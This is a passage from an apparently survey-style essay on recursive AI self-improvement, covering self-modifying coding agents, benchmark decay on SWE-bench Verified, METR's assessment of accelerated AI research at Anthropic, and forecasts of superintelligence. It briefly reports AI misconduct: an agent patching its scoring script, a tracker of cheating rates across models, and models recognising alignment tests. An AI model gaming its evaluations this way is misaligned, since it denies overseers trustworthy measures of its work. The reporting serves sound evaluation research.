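Of the 26 studies that claim to produce a better improver, seven instead compare two runs of the whole loop, one with an improver that can change and one with the improver frozen.

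*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example of this design. The system keeps an archive of coding agents that all run on the same language model. At each step it picks an agent, preferring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent joins the archive if it can still edit code. In the control run, the original agent makes every modification, instead of each agent modifying itself.

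*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), a secondary analysis, collects the results after 80 steps:

| Tasks solved | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20% | 14% |
| Best agent, frozen improver | 39% | 28% |
| Best agent, evolving improver | 50% | 38% |

With a frozen improver, the system still achieved about 60% of the total gain on each benchmark, so most of the progress did not require the improver to change. The remaining gain may well have required it, but on Polyglot that gain is only five tasks out of 50, and the scores come from tasks that also guided the search. The best evolved agent solved 30.7% of the full Polyglot benchmark.

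Even a large and certain difference between the two runs would not show that the later improver was better from the same starting point. The runs built up different archives, and after a few steps the evolving improver was working on agents that the frozen one never saw. One lucky early modification could give a run better agents to build on in all its later steps. The comparison measures the total benefit of letting the improver change, which is what someone deciding whether to allow it mainly needs to know, but it does not show that the system has become better at improving.

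Zhang, Hu and colleagues base that claim on the assumption that an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. This is plausible, but later work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine found that an agent's own benchmark score can differ from how well its descendants do. The descendants' scores don't isolate an agent's skill at making improvements either, because each descendant also inherits its parent's code. A direct test would give the first agent and the best agent the same number of attempts to modify the original code, then compare the results on new tasks.

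*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the system to let it also rewrite the procedure that proposes modifications. Its control freezes that procedure, which the paper presents as a test of whether gains come from a better self-improvement process, but the result again includes the effect of visiting different systems. *Hyperagents* also transferred its evolved improver to new tasks, but the task-solving agent moved with it. This is the other comparison that Chen, Zhu and Zheng rejected as a swap test.

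### Missing controls and reported failures

The survey counts what papers report. A study without a swap test may still have produced a better improver, and its authors may have run controls that they left out of the paper. So 4 in 26 is the share of these claims with direct evidence, and the share that are true could be higher or lower.

The survey's list of failures also needs careful reading. Of the 114 studies, 24 report gains on the development signal that an audit did not fully confirm. In 11 of these, the development signal and the audit gave conflicting results for the same systems. In 5, the audited gain was smaller or did not carry over to a different kind of task, and in 7 it reversed in later rounds or failed to recur in other runs. The remaining study is AIDE², whose agent patched a scoring script. Six of the 24 cases concern a baseline, an ablation or a rejected candidate instead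 of the paper's proposed method.

Twenty-two of these cases are among the 90 studies that call their system recursive self-improvement. That is 24% of the 90, but 85% of the 26 that report both scores in a form that could reveal a disagreement. Neither is a reliable failure rate. The first counts studies as successes even if they could not have detected a problem, and the second is probably inflated by papers that printed both scores because they differed. The coding is also uncertain, since the AI assistant and the human coder agreed on this item in only 70% of the sample. Measuring the real failure rate would require choosing the loops before anyone knew their results and recording both scores throughout. Only 10 of the 90 studies report both scores for the same rounds.

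## Observations from AI developers: worn-out benchmarks and measured acceleration

Most published loops are small compared with the one inside an AI company, where staff and AI agents build each new model together and use benchmark scores to judge whether it is better. Outsiders rarely see how well those scores stay reliable. SWE-bench Verified is an exception, because nearly every developer reported scores on it for about 18 months and its decline as a measure was public.

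### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

The benchmark has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model the project's code and a description of a real problem. The model edits the code, and a script then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. The edited code must pass tests that failed until the project's own developers fixed the problem, and must still pass tests that worked before. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having professional developers screen out unfair tasks from an older benchmark, so it started with fewer flawed tasks than most benchmarks.

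In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because of faulty tests, as the research group Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and in 59.4% of them it found tests that reject correct solutions. Many of these tests require a detail that the task description never mentions, such as a particular function name, and others check for features it doesn't request.

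The audit covered only tasks that were hard for a strong model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 tasks it represents are still 16% of the 500. A model that solved every task correctly with no knowledge of the hidden tests would therefore probably score not far above 84%, and the leading models had already reached about 80%.

The other reason was that models had seen some of the problems in training, since the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce the original fix, or specific details of the task, for some problems. A model that remembers the fix can pass an unfair test because it knows which function name the test requires, so the two faults make each other worse. Once models solve most of the fair tasks, the remaining points go mainly to those that remember the unfair ones, and the score increasingly measures memory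 even if no model cheats.

This does more harm to comparisons between models from different developers or years, which were the benchmark's main use, than to experiments like Xia and colleagues', which compare two harnesses around the same model. In those experiments, whatever the model remembers helps both harnesses, so most of the bias cancels out.

Benchmark scores also count work that a project would not want. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, review AI-written changes that had passed the tests. METR reported that they would refuse roughly half, after it adjusted for their refusal of some human fixes that the projects had accepted. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt each, and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would, so an agent in ordinary use would probably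 do better.

Newer benchmarks aim to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a change. One is *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model. Better models therefore still have plenty of room to improve on that score. But deciding whether a change deserves merging takes judgement, so the scores may have biases that a test suite's would not. Nobody yet knows how reliable the scores will be after developers have spent a year trying to raise them.

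### How often released models cheat

Benchmark scores are also harder to compare if some models earn more of them by cheating. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
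| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates vary widely, even between two models from Google. If a loop switched from one of these models to another, its score could change because the new model cheats more or less often, even if the quality of its work stayed the same. The size of that effect can't be estimated from these rates, since the scenarios may not resemble the tasks in a benchmark or a laboratory's research. The low rates at the top of the ranking are encouraging, but a public ranking gives developers a reason to train against it, and a model could learn to avoid the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan tests for while still cheating in other ways.

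### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A developer can guard against the faults of any one benchmark by combining many. Anthropic combines them in an internal index, which provides much of the public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026).

Anthropic invited METR to do the study while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly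 Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try those models itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates behind and around that judgement vary a good deal:

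| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Same method with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The index, called AECI, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's published index assumes that each model m has one level of capability C and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

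s( a_b · (C_m − D_b) )

where s is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. Fitting this formula to many scores at once places all the models on one scale, even if no two of them took exactly the same tests. Progress is the rise in C per year.

The formula also lets a few faulty test items or lucky answers move the index noticeably when benchmarks are nearly solved. The logistic curve flattens at the top, so a rise from 97% to 98% implies about ten times as large a gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 51%. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, Bot Mutiny reports. On SWE-bench Verified, the last few points depended partly on whether a model remembered unfair tests, so they may be the worst points to weight heavily.

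Measuring acceleration depends on the scale even more than measuring progress does. If a scale is stretched at the top, steady improvement looks like a speed-up. The analysis requires an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and when METR varied this assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the data can't be used to determine which is right. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the uncertainty in the estimate of 1.9.

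METR says the figure of 1.4 across all developers may be lower because either Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks and so inflate its index relative to Epoch's independent one. This bias would create an acceleration only if it grew over time.

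The estimate also rose over a short period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that it was at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, then about 1.7 in the documentation for a later Haiku model, and 1.9 once METR included the newest internal models. With only the public models, he says, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The internal models make a lasting change more likely, but they are also the evidence outsiders are least able to check.

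### What the redactions leave out

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered to those conclusions.

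So the index is the part of the case that METR could show, and METR evidently considers the rest stronger. But it also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A reader who trusts METR can give the twofold estimate more weight than the index alone would justify, but can't be much more certain of the exact figure.

METR disclosed two more reasons for caution about its own position. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's willingness to criticise redactions could also affect its future access to companies. Separately, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

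### Faster work on well-specified tasks

The assessment gives fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models were improving faster on tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it is unclear how far this applies to more complex work. It probably applies least to open-ended research, since the gains on *TasteVal* and RSI Bench also came on goals that somebody else had set.

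The interviews mostly describe an increase in the number of experiments. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. This could double the pace of progress even if the average idea were no better, or somewhat worse. It may also reduce the need for judgement, because a team that can test ten ideas quickly doesn't have to know in advance which one will work. But when an experiment needs a long training run, someone must again choose which ideas to test.

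METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described early signs of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly states that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose.

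In the first weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, some of them claimed that it had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but a smaller or different one than people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The corrections all concerned who had supplied the idea or how valuable it was. Anthropic checked only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

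### How much of the acceleration is research compute?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It says this estimate is substantially uncertain, and thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Training compute is what a company uses to train its models at full scale. Researchers also need compute to try out ideas, and faster growth in that could have contributed even if training compute kept to its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it did. If AI makes researchers more productive, they produce more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more processors. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood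 Research, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour and the company also doubles research compute, the added labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the added compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, so together they double it. On a logarithmic scale, where the two contributions add, labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. If the 80% that METR credits to AI is divided in the same proportion, AI's share falls to 44% and the other 36% goes to research compute.

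Anthropic does not publish how much its research compute has grown, so Tadepalli infers the growth from the company's incentives. His conclusion that AI's share is below half holds only if that growth was large. If AI made researchers four times as productive, research compute would also have to grow at least 2.8-fold as a result for the formula to put AI's share below 50%. A company short of processors might not manage that, because every processor it gives to researchers is one it can't use to train models or serve customers.

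The disagreement is also partly about what it means to attribute something to AI. If Anthropic expanded research compute because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, neither the extra compute nor the extra ideas would have existed without AI, and METR's 80% may be a reasonable estimate of AI's total effect. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting what would happen if a government limited research compute, a policy he thinks his result supports.

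The acceleration could also matter under Anthropic's own rules, which include a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains this better than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

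### What staff report about their own speed

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October 2026. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure also measures something different from the twofold estimate, because a researcher can finish a day's work in an hour and still wait a week for a training run.

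Cotra tries to connect a doubled pace of capability progress with the increase in labour that staff report. Because capability also depends on training compute, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and research compute matter equally, and research compute stays on its old path, labour would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. After adding an allowance for easy ideas that researchers have already used up, Cotra estimates an increase of about ten times, close to what staff report.

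That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation assumes that research compute did not accelerate. If compute grew as much as effective labour, as Tadepalli supposes, an increase of two to three times in each would be enough to double progress, before correcting for used-up ideas. The same doubling is therefore compatible with very different effects on researchers, and we can't tell from the staff's figure which is right.

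People are also poor judges of their own speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 programming tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. Today's models are far more capable, so the slowdown is weak evidence about their effect, but the developers' misjudgment still matters for surveys.

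Survey estimates also depend on how the question is worded. An earlier survey had put the productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers what this would mean on one straightforward reading. Anthropic would value its current AI help as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls an effect that large very unlikely. An employee who answers "four times" may be thinking only of the tasks for which they use the model, where it helps most.

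METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids self-reports. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Each had eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

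This is much better evidence than a poll, though it comes from a pilot with one task. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure the total effect of using AI. As with the compute multiplier in *TasteVal*, a small advantage in the final result can correspond to a large saving in time. The task also came with a metric, the program's running time, so participants didn't have to decide what was worth improving.

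### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Such measures affect decisions, because Anthropic uses them to argue that its models are safe enough. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on non-public evidence, namely internal tests of AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

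In its original review, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and its questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument left out the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model could not do research in key fields by itself.

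The next review concerned a closer decision, Anthropic's statement in its public report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

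The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it can decide which side of a threshold a company reports. This is a version of Goodhart's law that needs no dishonesty, because when several defensible analyses give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, a company that would rather stay below 2 can choose one that keeps it there. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

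Staff surveys became more important in these reports partly because models began passing the internal tests of research ability. Failing such a test can show that a model is not yet dangerous, but passing it does not show whether the model can only do a few hours of well-defined work or could run a research programme. The company must then rely on slower, more subjective evidence just as the question of danger becomes more pressing.

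### Counting code

Developers also point to the share of their code that AI writes, which is now more than half at the leading companies. This share is a poor measure of speed. A company where AI writes 90% of the code could be producing ten times as much code as before, if people still write as many lines as they did, or the same amount, if people write a tenth as many.

The total amount of code is somewhat more informative. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. All of the models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

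If research output depends equally on code and on everything else a researcher does, in the same kind of formula that Tadepalli uses, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI-written code is wordier, or people merge changes they would not previously have bothered with, the useful amount may have grown only threefold, which would raise output by a factor of 1.7. The result depends heavily on the assumed quality of the added code, and maintainers refused half of the passing changes on SWE-bench Verified, which is a reason to doubt that quality. The problem may be smaller at Anthropic, whose engineers presumably review what they merge.

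If the amount of code became a target, it would be among the easiest of these signals to inflate, since a model can always write more. It also doesn't measure whether the experiments the code ran were worth running.

### When ideas outrun the testing

Scientists outside the AI companies report a similar but smaller change in their work. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would allow about 1.2 times as much work, far less than the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. The survey also relies on self-reports, so it has the same weakness.

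About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Anthropic's researchers may have avoided this so far because their experiments run on computers, so more processors and faster coding shorten the wait in a way that isn't possible for a biologist who has to grow cells.

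We can't tell from a growing backlog whether the new hypotheses are any good. AI may be helping scientists think of better hypotheses, or just more of them. If the list doubles while testing capacity stays the same, scientists can test only half as large a share of it, and choosing the right hypotheses to test becomes more valuable than adding new ones.

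## Forecasts: what a decaying signal does to predictions of rapid progress

After METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, several forecasters brought forward the date by which they expect superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually everything). They reason that better models speed up AI research, which produces better models sooner. This loop can continue only if developers can still tell which changes are improvements, and most of the forecasters take this for granted.

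### From doubled progress to superintelligence

Cotra infers from the doubling that Anthropic's researchers now get about ten times as much done as they would without AI. She compares this to a time warp that gives each researcher ten days for every day outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have matched it. If each better model speeds up the researchers further, what she calls a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

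The tenfold figure magnifies any error in the benchmark index behind METR's estimate. Suppose better algorithms and growing training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress, and training compute stays on its old trend. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra squares that to get the increase in labour, which is ninefold before allowing for used-up ideas. If the pace rose 1.4-fold, METR's lower estimate for models from all developers, algorithms would need to improve only 1.8 times as fast and labour to rise 3.2-fold.

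Compounding also requires each future rise in the index to help research as much as past rises did. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Still, recent forecasts have mostly been too slow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI research accelerates sharply during 2027. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year. A sceptic who discounts METR's index should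 also explain why so many informed people, including some who had seen the redacted evidence, revised their views in the same direction.

### When the loop sustains itself

A more explicit model comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as staff and training compute, stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their condition for it is

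(g_A / g_R) · a · b > 1

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and g_R is the growth rate of total research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises as models need less compute to reach a given level of capability. a is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and b is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by one.

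Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1. They put b at about 6.5, so a tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points. The loop then sustains itself if a exceeds 1/6.5, which means each new point must make research more than about 15% more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit from AI was close to zero. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, which makes the left side of the condition about 0.59. A loop of that strength would fade without outside inputs, but with them, progress would be about 2.4 times as fast as those inputs alone could sustain, since 1 + 0.59 + 0.59² + … = 2.4.

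The 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit grew, so the latest points may have added more. Staff reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a twelvefold gain with the best internal model in October. If both figures are right, the threefold rise would exceed the 15% threshold as long as the best model gained fewer than about seven points in between, or about three and a half if labour supplies only half of research effort. But the two surveys asked different questions, and people judge their own speed badly. In a July note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

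Both a and b depend on the ECI. If developers train towards its benchmarks, algorithmic gains will seem to add more capability than they do. The survey results for a would then need to show that researchers benefit less from each new ECI point, and surveys are poorly suited to detecting that.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition, so AI research could accelerate without much change in what AI can do elsewhere. Within research, they expect larger gains on tasks whose results take few resources to check, such as making a trained model run faster, than on tasks whose results take many, such as choosing a model's architecture. If two processes each used half the compute in training and AI could improve only one of them, even eliminating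 that process's compute would only double overall efficiency, so progress would speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, similarly compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low ones.

Experimental compute is another possible bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how far research labour can replace it, and their two models gave different answers. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the recent doubling rules out the strictest views of this bottleneck, because labour accelerated and compute did not. His argument is weaker if Tadepalli is right that research compute grew faster as well. Davidson treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI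 research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, which he thinks "could go either way". Even without continued acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Research judgement as extra compute

A team that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them, so forecasters can treat research judgement as a multiplier on experimental compute. Greenblatt's formula for software progress gives research compute an exponent of 0.45. If the leading models' multiplier on *TasteVal* kept doubling every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year, and progress would be 16^0.45, or about 3.5, times as fast with the same labour and processors.

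But the multipliers fell by about half when the experimenters withheld the tasks' score. In this formula, a drop of that size would cut progress by 27%. Extending the trend to open-ended research assumes that the models will have an equally good signal there or will learn to build one.

Some evidence suggests that judgement is also improving on real research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Those decisions arose in projects that people had already chosen.

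Lifland and colleagues also extrapolate research taste, among other measures, to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their main results are:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Full forecasting model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
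| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of productivity gain per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods use data from the same company and several use the same index. A fault in that index would shift several of the dates together. The full model had also just failed to predict the acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues have not worked out why.

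### Reed's Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, but developers lack the data to let them practise most tasks, and simulation can't supply it. An isolated data centre full of automated researchers would therefore raise its test scores without becoming much more capable in the world.

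Reed supports the claim that skill needs practice by pointing to how uneven AI abilities are. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. It describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed argues that if training on one skill gave models many others, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now.

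Experiments with research loops suggest that skills do transfer to some extent. AIDE² became better at weather forecasting without having been selected for it, and the Mendel Gödel Machine kept part of its gains when applied to repairing real software. But a computer could score these new tasks within hours, as it could the old ones, so we can't infer that skill at improving code would make a system good at running a company.

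Reed's argument about missing data depends on the difference between a record of a task and writing about it. Code is unusual because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, AI developers have descriptions, commentary and advice. Training on these is like teaching a program chess from commentary instead of games. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

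The strongest reply to this is better sample efficiency, the ability to learn more from each example. Reed is right that no amount of efficiency helps if the relevant data is "literally zero", but few important tasks leave no records at all. If a task yields 100 usable records a year and current methods need 10,000, a hundredfold gain in efficiency makes one year's records enough. Reed doubts that such gains are coming, because he thinks most past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge for the same view, and a study by Ho and colleagues for the opposite view that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further.

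A system could also learn on the job after leaving the data centre. Reed objects that the automated researchers couldn't tell which learning algorithm was best without a diverse set of real problems for testing, but this is probably the weakest part of Reed's argument. A laboratory could withhold all its material on, say, law or chemistry from training, then measure how quickly each algorithm learns the field. The test would be imperfect, since fields with good records differ from those without them, but it would be far better than nothing.

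His case against simulation is stronger. Borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can simulate which product customers will prefer if the customers don't know until they choose. Models can also recognise some simulations. According to METR's *Notes*, recent models can increasingly distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake. A good result in a simulation may therefore not predict what the model does elsewhere.

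Reed also relies on METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. He takes this to suggest that developers can raise the score without maintainers accepting more of the changes. The study found a gap between the two measures, but it did not find that one rises while the other stays flat. If maintainers always accepted half of the passing changes, a model with twice as many passing changes would also have twice as many accepted.

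The objection to simulation mostly doesn't apply to AI research itself. A data centre that trains a model is carrying out the actual process rather than simulating it, and researchers can measure, without asking customers, whether a new algorithm reaches the same loss with less compute. Reed's argument therefore allows for very fast gains in efficiency but limits how much those gains help other fields, much as in the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

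AI companies are not isolated either, since they sell their models and can learn from how people use them. Reed expects superintelligence to come through this kind of deployment, so his disagreement with the faster forecasts is mostly about how quickly outside evidence arrives. He may trust that evidence too much, since he treats voters, customers and profits as the final test. A customer can approve an answer because it is convincing, and a company that trains on such approval creates another signal that can decay. Deployment works best as a check when users later find out whether the advice was right.

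### Mathematics and proof checkers

Mathematics is hard to reconcile with the expectation that isolated loops will improve only at tests. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so a false proof can't pass by luck, however many candidates a loop tries. The remaining risks are a bug in the checker and a formal statement that differs from the intended theorem. Mathematicians can check the statement themselves, since it is usually much shorter than the proof.

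Progress under this kind of signal has been very fast. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours. The solution is a real discovery, so a system can make enormous progress without customers or markets if its signal is sound. This is consistent with Reed's view that AI will do best at tasks whose substance is text, since a proof is about the purest example of such a task.

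The same results prompted a protest, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on behalf of 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them from a textbook. They fear that a large number of hastily announced true-or-false verdicts could damage that process.

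Here the signal decays even though it contains no errors. The checker is as reliable as before about whether a theorem is true, but the connection between proving a theorem and understanding it has weakened. That connection held because people could seldom prove a theorem without understanding it. A loop that selects for checked proofs does not also select for proofs that people can learn from.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is thousands of pages long, too much for one person to absorb fully. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most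 but says that universities and journals were rewarding the number of published results long before AI arrived. His point suggests that this number was already a flawed proxy for understanding, and that AI has made the flaw much harder to ignore. Neither reply gives a way to measure understanding, so proofs are still the best signal a loop can select on.

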